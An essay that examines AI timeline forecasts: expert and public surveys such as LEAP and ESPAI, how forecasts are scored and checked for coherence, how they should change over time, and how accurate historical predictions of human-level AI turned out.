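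The lifetime estimate could be useful as a rough lower guide. It gave a date when training would reach the scale of a human life, and AI was passing exams meant for young adults within a few years of that date. A forecaster in 2020 would have been right to expect something impressive around 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, but badly wrong to expect the end of human work.

### Words heard and words read

Children and AI models can also be compared by how much data they learn from. Frank estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. Meta trained its model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a typical three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, roughly 300,000 times the upper limit for a three-year-old. A child who heard a million words a month would need more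 than 900,000 years to hear that many.

In the article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the psychologist Laura Schulz compares the gap between GPT-4's data and a child's to the gap between Tokyo's population and the number of people in the room where she was speaking. Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants, so a ratio of 300,000 would mean about 47 people in the room.

A ratio of word counts is a poor measure of how inefficiently AI learns. Llama 3 was trained on text about law, chemistry and programming, while three-year-olds mostly talk about everyday things such as meals. A model wouldn't need 11 trillion words to learn a toddler's vocabulary. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, which a word count omits.

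A fairer comparison gives a model about as many words as a child hears and then tests both on the same skill. Frank's models, given that much language, didn't show a child's acceleration. The child-scale models in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* hadn't mastered "a" and "the". These results show a real gap, but not how much of it comes from the learning method and how much from the child's other senses.

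The gap could delay human-level AI if companies run out of text. Aschenbrenner notes that removing duplicates from a large archive of the internet leaves about 30 trillion tokens, only twice what Llama 3 was trained on. Companies can train on the same text more than once, but the benefit falls quickly after about sixteen passes. He thinks progress could stall, but he expects researchers to find a way around the problem.

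The gap is also a reason for optimism, because children show that it is possible to learn from far less data. Aschenbrenner says a student reads a difficult mathematics textbook slowly, discusses it with friends and tries the exercises until they make sense, while a language model in training skims it once. He thinks models could learn much more from the same text if they studied it more as the student does.

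Converting the ratio of 300,000 into a date requires an assumption about how fast algorithms will reduce AI's need for data. According to Aschenbrenner, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year. There is little reason to expect the need for data to fall at the same rate, because an algorithm can save computation without saving any data. If the two rates were equal, AI would close the gap of about 5.5 orders of magnitude and match a child's efficiency in about eleven years.

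AI may not need to learn as efficiently as a child to do most jobs. A company with recordings of ten million customer calls can use a model that learns slowly from each one. But a surgeon who finds something during an operation that nobody has described before has only one example to learn from, and a machine that replaced her would have to learn from that one example too.

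## How can a forecast be checked before its date arrives?

At the end of 2027, readers can compare Aschenbrenner's forecast with what AI can do. The median LEAP expert's date for AGI is 2050, when many of the panelists will have retired. A forecaster who won't be scored for decades has little to gain from being careful. A promised prize adds little incentive, because $200 payable in 2050 is worth only about $62 today at 5% interest.

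The institute has good scoring rules for questions that get an answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* uses the Brier score for probabilities, the squared error for single estimates and a lopsided penalty for the points on a person's curve. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. If it arrives earlier than that, each year of error adds three times as much to her penalty as it would if AGI arrived later. She thinks an earlier arrival is a third as likely as a later one, so the two risks balance and she minimizes her expected penalty by giving her real 25% point. But nobody can apply the penalty until AGI arrives.

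Other questions will never have an agreed answer. LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale from a leading brand of windshield wipers (level 5) to the rise of humans (level 10). The institute calls this question inherently subjective and won't score it. Instead, it offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written explanations, which encourages good arguments but not necessarily accurate forecasts.

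Researchers can learn something about a forecast before its date arrives by having a panel of people decide the answer, checking whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, and tracking how the answers change over time.

### Letting other people decide

Intersubjective resolution settles a question by people's judgement instead of by measurement. LEAP uses published data where it can, such as employment statistics. When no such data exist, it plans to ask the panel on the closing date for its best estimate of the true value and score the earlier forecasts against that estimate. Every question then gets an answer on a known date, but forecasters are predicting what the panel will believe, which may differ from what will happen.

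A faster method scores forecasters before the closing date, based on how well they predict one another's answers. The LEAP report names two versions, reciprocal scoring and choice matching, but does not commit to either.

Suppose Ines will earn more the closer her answer is to the median of a second group of forecasters, whom she can't talk to. If she thinks they are careful and have the same evidence as she does, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the right one, so she has a reason to think hard about HLMI today. But suppose she has seen an unreleased model and gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2030, while she expects the others to say 10%. She will earn most by answering 10%, which leaves out what she learned from the model.

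This method also doesn't penalize mistakes that forecasters share. If everyone has read that researchers expect HLMI in 2047, everyone can score well by repeating that date. A good score shows that a person put in some effort and understands other forecasters, but it is much weaker evidence that she knows when HLMI will arrive.

### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, LEAP described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. Some details of each are below, with the average expert's answer.

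| Scenario | Software | Novels | Household robots | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take a person about 8 hours | Need heavy rewriting | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | 28% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Good enough for mainstream publishers | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | 49% |
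| Rapid | No human freelancer can do better | Worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too | 23% |

The report gives the first and last averages, and the 49% is what remains after subtracting both from 100%. When the institute published the averages in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, so the 23% is a predicted share of panelists. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches progress so far, and the 23% can then be compared with the share who choose "rapid".

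A share of votes is not a probability. Let p be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The share she should expect is

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

These three invented panelists hold different beliefs about AI, but they should all answer 23%.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
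|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Tomas | 10% | 70% | 18% | 23% |
| Wei | 30% | 70% | 3% | 23% |

Only Rosa's answer equals her probability of rapid progress, because she expects the whole panel to agree about what happened. Tomas thinks rapid progress is unlikely, but he expects many panelists to think it happened even if it didn't. Wei thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Tomas does, but gives the same answer.

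The expected share is the best answer only if the institute scores by squared error, as LEAP does for single estimates. If it scored by absolute error, Tomas should answer 18%, the share he expects in the more likely case.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the problem to an election forecast. A prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give his chance of winning the election, which might be 70% or 90%.

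Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance would seem to have to answer 100%. But if answers are scored by squared error, the answer with the lowest expected penalty is 51%, the same as the probability. Bouchard's objection still applies to real respondents, because few would calculate this during a survey, and those who named the most likely outcome would answer 100%.

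titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* models, took up the argument and found that the institute had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked what share of the panel would pick "rapid" progress. A footnote in the report described the question as being about the panel's most common choice, and the main text presented the result as the chance of rapid progress. titotal shows that the first two have different answers. The last two can also differ. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel will pick "rapid" with a 90% chance if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

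If the report's writers confused these questions, respondents probably did too. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were being asked. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The institute had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because respondents understood it in opposite ways.

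The institute's staff defended the design. To score the panel's accuracy, they need a fixed way to decide which scenario came true, because people may disagree about that in 2030. Ezra Karger of the institute gave the example of Bob, who will insist that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is useless, but his prediction of what his colleagues will say can be informative, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. Karger also said that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence.

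titotal accepts that scoreable questions are useful and that the rest of the report stands, but replies that one question can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel. A person who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely, or may think the panelists will answer at random.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but we still can't tell how likely the experts think rapid progress is, because some of them predicted the panel's answers, at least one predicted AI progress itself, and nobody knows how many did each.

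Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario seemed far too fast, especially for robots, since the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. A member of the institute's team replied that some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached it. Since then, METR's estimates of AI's ability on software tasks have made the software part of that scenario look close or already met, while the robotics part still looks hard to meet.

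This disagreement makes the 23% harder to interpret. If people can't agree whether the slow scenario describes the present, the panel of 2030 is unlikely to be unanimous about which scenario came true. Rosa's assumption is then wrong, and the expected share of votes differs from the probability. For anyone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely, the share is usually higher than the probability, because even a few mistaken votes for rapid progress in the likely case that it doesn't happen add more than the missing votes take away in the unlikely case that it does.

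In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average chance of 14% that a similar rapid scenario will best match AI progress in 2030. Wladawsky-Berger gives the averages for the other groups as 16% for AI experts, 13% for superforecasters and 18% for the public. The AI experts' figure is lower than LEAP's 23%, which would fit with the LEAP question having inflated the answers. But the two studies differ in their respondents and dates, so the comparison is only weak evidence of this.

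titotal suggests asking people directly for the chance of each scenario, and then adding a question or two about the panel that the institute can score. The direct answer would show what experts believe about AI, and the others would show how well they predict the panel. This would make a long question longer, but it is a small price for knowing what the answers mean.

### Do the answers fit together?

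In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a better question about AGI, one that a majority of the panel would settle. A majority vote has a definite outcome, so the answer is a real probability, though still one about the panel's judgment. The definition also requires that running the AI cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert's date of 2050 is a conditional median, since it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. For a single forecaster who held these views together with the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 would be

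0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The same calculation works for the other years:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts this forecaster's overall chance of AGI at 50% in about 2057. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early for her and omits her one-in-five chance that AGI won't arrive this century.

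Strictly, we can't do this multiplication for the panel, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Here is an example with a panel of three.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Second panelist | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third panelist | 50% | 50% | 25% |
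| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall chance is 28.5%. With other numbers, the product could be too low instead. It is exact if ranking panelists by how likely they think AGI is gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it, because the same person then has the median answer to both questions. Most real panelists probably fit this pattern, so 40% is a reasonable guess for LEAP. The institute could replace the guess by multiplying each panelist's two answers and publishing the median product.

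Coherence checks can also compare answers to different questions. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and manages a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, without costing more than people do. AGI as LEAP defines it would very probably exist by then. So anyone who gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance by the end of 2030 should give AGI a similar chance by that date. Yet the forecaster in the AGI table doesn't reach 20% until 2039.

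One explanation for the mismatch is that 23% was never a probability. Other possible explanations are that 23% is an average while the AGI figures are medians, and that the rapid scenario can be the best match without coming true in full. But a reader who had treated 23% as the chance of rapid progress could have noticed from this comparison that something was wrong.

A coherent forecast can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives AGI no chance before the year 3000 passes every test in this section so far. Incoherence is more informative, because when two answers contradict each other, as the HLMI and FAOL dates do, we know before the event that at least one must be wrong.

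### How a forecast should change

If Ines gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2045 today but expects to say 60% next month, she already has a reason to say 60% now. Her probability may rise or fall when news comes in, but the rises and falls she expects should cancel out:

average of the probabilities she expects to give next year = the probability she gives today.

This applies to the chance of an event by a fixed date, but not to the median year, which can predictably move later.

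Suppose a forecaster thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and that her median is 18 years away. The yearly chance h must satisfy

(1 − h)¹⁸ = 0.5,

so h is about 3.8%. If a year passes without HLMI or any other relevant news, her median is still 18 years away, which makes it one calendar year later than before. Only 17 years now remain until the original date, and the chance of HLMI by then is

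1 − 0.5^(17/18) = 48%.

Her forecast is coherent even though the median moved and the probability fell. At the start of the year, she gave a 3.8% chance that HLMI would arrive that year, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and a 96.2% chance that it would not, which would lower the probability to 48%. The weighted average is 0.038 × 100% + 0.962 × 48%, or 50%, which is the probability she started with.

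The shape of the whole curve determines how far the median moves when a year passes without HLMI. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, Ines can rule out the 10% she had placed before then. Her chance for 2045 falls from 50% to 44%, and after a four-year wait her median has moved six years, from 2045 to about 2051. Karl gave HLMI almost no chance before 2042, so he learns hardly anything from the same wait, and his median moves by about two months. A critic therefore has to know the shape of the curve before calling a slipping date a mistake.

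There is also a limit to how much a probability should swing. If a coherent forecaster starts at p, and we square each change in her probability and add them up until the outcome is known, the total should average

p × (1 − p).

If a forecaster updates rationally, the squares of the changes in her probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question is resolved, where p is her starting probability. For a starting probability of 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% and back again has already reached 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. She may just have received contradictory news, but if her total is too high on average over many questions, she is overreacting to each piece of news.

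### Revisions in real forecasts

The ESPAI median for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round. If respondents had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived yet, the median would have moved later, so something must have surprised them, most likely the progress of language models. All three changes between rounds were towards earlier dates, but that isn't much evidence of a predictable drift. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

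The change also looks smaller as a probability. A straight line between the 50% and 80% points of the 2023 curve gives about a 57% chance of HLMI by 2061, up from 50% in 2016. The curve is so flat there that a fourteen-year shift in the median corresponds to a rise of only about seven percentage points.

Each ESPAI round also surveys a largely new group of people, who may never have seen the earlier results. If news about AI reaches researchers gradually, the group's average can move in the same direction for years even if no individual breaks the rule. Analysts also have to use the same method for every round. *Forecasting AI Progress* recalculated the 2016 median by taking the median of each parameter of people's fitted curves, and got 2058 instead of 2061. That three-year difference, caused by the method alone, is larger than the one-year change between the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

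On Metaculus, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later during 2025 and 2026, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. Forecasts that are always a few years away, which people sometimes mock, can be consistent with a constant yearly chance of the event. If the median is two years off, that chance is 29%, and each year without the event should move the median a year later. After the first such year, the chance of the event by the original date should fall from 50% to 29%.

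Repeated postponement does eventually count against a forecaster. If her median has stayed m years away for n years, she had given the event only a

2^(−n/m)

chance of not happening in that time. For a median that stays two years away, this is 59% after a year and a half, which is no embarrassment at all. After six years it is 12.5%, and after ten it is about 3%.

The Metaculus median for the "first general AI system" moved eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025, then changed little. Much happened in AI in 2025 and 2026, so a forecast of what AI can do should probably have moved earlier in those years. However, the Metaculus question depends on a particular list of tests, and forecasters may have become more confident in AI but less confident that anyone will run the tests. Changes in who was forecasting may also explain part of both the early shift and the later stability.

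To see whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to ask the same people twice. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 people with their earlier answers. These 49 saw the same definition of HLMI and the same form of the question as before, so changes in the wording or in who answered cannot explain any difference between the two sets of forecasts.

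The combined median of these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076. Three uneventful years would have moved a constant-chance forecast to about 2065, eleven years less than the group moved. A curve with a long tail, like Ines's, can move faster, but the simplest explanation is noise. The change was not statistically significant, and with 49 people a few large revisions can shift the median by a decade. The change therefore doesn't show that researchers became pessimistic about AI between 2016 and 2019.

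In 2019, a new sample of researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents had for 13 of 18 specific milestones. Their date for an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller was about 25 years earlier, although the 2019 question was stricter, asking when an AI would do this rather than when it could. Yet their date for human-level AI was 2060, almost the same as the 2016 group's. Someone who regards the milestones as steps towards human-level AI should expect it sooner if they expect the steps sooner. The researchers may have thought that the remaining steps were the ones that mattered, or they may have answered each question without considering the others.

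For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar comparison with more people. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The experts' average on the scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both rounds asked about 2040, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the increases.

Many participants changed their answers by much more than these small average increases. About 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, and a single level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Some had probably learned something, and others may have answered differently because they had no settled opinion. One rise in the average could be a reasonable response to nine months of news. But if the same people raise their answers again in each of the next few surveys,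 they will have reacted too slowly, and anyone who noticed the pattern could predict their next answer better than they could.

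## How accurate were the forecasts made before 2020?

Many older forecasts can now be checked because their dates have passed. Most predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s and 1960s that were clear enough to judge turned out to be wrong. Researchers did better in 2016, when AI Impacts asked them about narrower tasks such as winning at poker.

### The first dated predictions

Turing predicted that by about 2000 it would be possible to program a computer to imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so the computer could meet this standard even if many questioners recognized it.

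No program could do this in 2000, so the prediction was too early, by about 25 years at most. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people talk to a person and an AI model for five minutes and say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people took it for the human 73% of the time.

Turing also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast is too vague to judge, because in 2000 many people said that a chess program was thinking about its next move, though many philosophers would have contradicted them.

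Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this from a 1965 book, which would put the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates the sentence to 1960, which would put the deadline at 1980. The forecast was wrong either way, since no machine in 1985 could clean a hotel room or argue a case in court.

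Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage in those jobs. So Simon was predicting what machines could do, whatever the cost. That milestone is easier to reach than HLMI as ESPAI defines it.

The table adds predictions by Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, and the mathematician I. J. Good.

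| Prediction | Made in | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: a computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Failed; a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon: a computer will write music of "considerable aesthetic value" | 1957 | 1967 | Too vague |
| Minsky: machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | 1961 | "Within our lifetime" | Can't fail, because of "may" |
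| Good: machines will take over the hardest problems of science | 1962 | 1978 | Failed |
| Good: a machine will far surpass any person intellectually | 1970 | 1984–2004 | Failed |

Some of the most famous failed forecasts may not have been made as reported. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless with facts, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Sceptics were also less likely to make dated predictions. The mathematician Claude Shannon, for example, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, but he didn't name a year.

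### Michie's poll of 1972

The computer scientist Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. It asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". Michie published the answers only as a graph, but Muehlhauser gives the percentages:

| Answer | Share | Due |
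|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

Everyone who answered 20 years or less was wrong. Those who chose 20 to 50 years were also wrong if "adult human level" means doing every job. But the poll didn't define the term, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Someone who agrees with the *Nature* group that current AI is already generally intelligent could say that the end of that range, 2022, was only slightly too early. The last answer has no end date, so no delay can prove it wrong.

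*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) uses the poll to question whether early AI researchers were all wildly optimistic. The median answer was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years in most later surveys. The poll had 63 usable answers, while the main collection of published predictions contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The field's reputation for overoptimism therefore rests on a few well-known people.

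The poll offered only about five answers, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have had to choose 50. Little else is known about how the poll was done, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Still, the poll is good evidence that Simon's optimism was no longer typical by 1972, if it ever had been.

### Ninety-five published predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the year by which human-level AI was given a 50% chance if it was a set of probabilities.

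The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 (36%) were 16 to 25 years after the person made the prediction. Both of Good's predictions fit this pattern. 1978 was 16 years away when he predicted it, and 1994, the middle of the range he gave in 1970, was 24 years away.

One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important but won't embarrass them before they retire. Another is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this second explanation. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 were within five years of the expected death.

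The clustering could also be reasonable, since a forecaster who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving every year will always give the same waiting time. Even if researchers had put the median twenty years away every year from 1956 to 2012, they would have given AI a 14% chance (2^(−56/20)) of not arriving in that time. A sensible forecaster could therefore have this poor record through bad luck.

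Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with short timelines could have failed by 2012. A 1970 prediction of AI in sixty years, for example, could not have failed by then.

Their best-known result was that experts and non-experts gave almost the same dates. They reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts predicted that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. If correct, this would suggest that knowing about AI doesn't help people forecast it.

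Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and treated the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Five people, including Brooks and Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made this error.

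Armstrong then divided the predictions by the person's occupation:

| Group | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people trying to build general AI giving the earliest dates, perhaps because optimists choose that work. But Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", and different dates don't show that any group was more accurate.

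The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts from an edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection had ties to the futurist circle, and a search by machine-learning researchers might have found quite different predictions.

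AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that individual predictions must often be wrong by decades, because they contradict each other. It adds that the predictions may still be informative as a group. It estimates that public statements give median dates up to a decade earlier than surveys, and that asking groups who are especially optimistic about AI can make the median about two decades earlier.

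### The milestones of 2016

The 2016 round of ESPAI allows a much better test. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI and 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*. At least 24 people answered each question.

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. In the survey, "feasible" meant achievable within a year, so if an AI had publicly achieved a milestone by February 2023, he counted it as feasible a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey.

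He used only the fixed-probabilities form, because the earliest date in the fixed-years form was still three years away. For each milestone, he took the median number of years given for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and used the highest of these probabilities whose date had passed. For example, the medians for transcribing speech were 5, 10 and 20 years, and only the first of those dates had passed, so he scored it as a 10% forecast.

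Levermore estimated that respondents expected about 9 of the 32 milestones to have happened, and judged that 10 had. These are the results by probability:

| Chance given | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 (poker) | 1 |

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives the survey's forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. A second copy of the post gives 0.19, but the published table produces 0.21. Levermore calls this "a fairly good job". He calculated that the score would have been worse if every forecast date had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or 1.5 times as close (0.29).

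A score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. Someone who knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, but had no idea which, could have answered 31% for each and scored

0.3125 × (1 − 0.3125) = 0.21.

Nobody knew that total in advance, but a forecaster who took the experts' expected total of 9 and gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well. The experts were good at predicting how many milestones would be reached but poor at predicting which ones.

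Six milestones that were achieved despite a 10% forecast account for 71% of the total penalty, adding 0.81 each. They were making a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult question. Four tasks that respondents gave at least a 50% chance were not achieved, and three of those were video games.

Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones and got a score of 0.31, which he took as a sign that the experts had some idea which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and his result was worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Of the eight milestones with a forecast of 50% or more, four happened. If eight milestones were chosen at random, there would be about a 19% chance that at least four of them had happened.

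The evidence on timing is also weaker than it appears from his figures. Using only three probabilities exaggerates the effect of small shifts, since moving a date by a few months can change a forecast from 50% to 10%. Drawing straight lines between each milestone's three points instead gives scores of about 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The results are therefore some evidence against much earlier dates, but almost none against slightly later ones.

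### Deciding what counts

Deciding whether each milestone has happened also takes judgment. Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 of them had happened, a wide range for past events. Laboratories may also have been able to do things they hadn't announced or tried.

Two graders disagreed about one milestone, writing an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore judged that AI hadn't achieved it by February 2023. The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted it as achieved in 2023, but he agreed with Levermore on the other ten successes.

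Whether the Atari milestone was met also depends on how strictly it is read. In 2020 Google DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. The milestone covered "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds, so Levermore could reasonably judge that it had not been met, though a more generous judge would have counted it.

Changing the verdict on the essay alone would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. Changing the verdict on Atari too would raise it to 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Two debatable decisions can turn a fairly good record into a bad one, so the score can't support a strong conclusion about the experts' skill.

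### What has happened since

Levermore marked 22 milestones as not reached. Current language models now clearly meet the essay milestone, and very probably the translation milestone, which only requires the standard of someone who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator.

The most surprising success is in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, where the milestone was to do as well as the best human entrants. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best student scored 90. The model didn't sit the exam under the students' conditions, but the gap in scores is large. In 2016 the median respondent had given this milestone a 10% chance within 15 years and a 50% chance within 35, but it took about nine and a half years.

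Other milestones are hard to settle because nobody has much reason to try them. One requires a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, around 50,000. Programs that train on millions of games against themselves already beat everyone, so a company would gain little from limiting a program's training. The laundry milestone is also hard to settle, because it requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, and a video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show that.

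Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to both question forms and gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years, by mid-2026. In 2023, Alexander counted nine of the 20 as having happened, and translation probably makes ten. If the forecasts were well calibrated, somewhat more than ten should have happened by the deadline, so the record still looks reasonable.

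### From narrow tasks to HLMI

Researchers who forecast narrow tasks well could still be wrong about HLMI. Most of the milestones that could be scored had median dates within ten years, while the 2016 median for HLMI was 45 years away. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades. The long-range forecast for the Putnam was far too late, but a single case is weak evidence about other long-range forecasts.

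The date of HLMI also depends on when AI can do the hardest task, which may not be on the list. A researcher could correctly forecast progress in poker, Python and essay writing without being able to predict when a robot will be able to look after a toddler. By Levermore's count, AI had achieved none of the three physical milestones: folding laundry, assembling Lego and winning a 5-kilometre race.

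The 32 results aren't independent tests either, because large language models were responsible for several of the successes. A researcher who foresaw that one development would have looked much more accurate on all of those than one who missed it, even if the two agreed about everything else.

### The American public's forecast for 2026

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about high-level machine intelligence. They defined it in *High-level machine intelligence* as machines that can do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human at each task. They told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service.

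The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the ESPAI method and got a 50% chance by 2026. That date comes from the fitted curves, because nobody was asked about 2026. Some people may also have answered close to 50% because they had no idea, and curve fitting can't separate those answers from a real belief that HLMI was near.

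This definition is easier to meet than ESPAI's. The median human is very bad at surgery, so a machine wouldn't have to match a surgeon. But the median human can clean a bathroom, carry a sofa upstairs and dress a child, and robots in 2026 are much worse at such work. They will almost certainly not reach the milestone by the end of 2026.

That doesn't refute the forecast, which also gave failure a 50% chance, and HLMI arriving in 2025 wouldn't have confirmed it. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. Judging someone's 50% forecasts requires many of them. If twenty unrelated events each have a 50% chance, the probability that three or fewer happen is only about 0.1%, so that result would be strong evidence against the forecaster.

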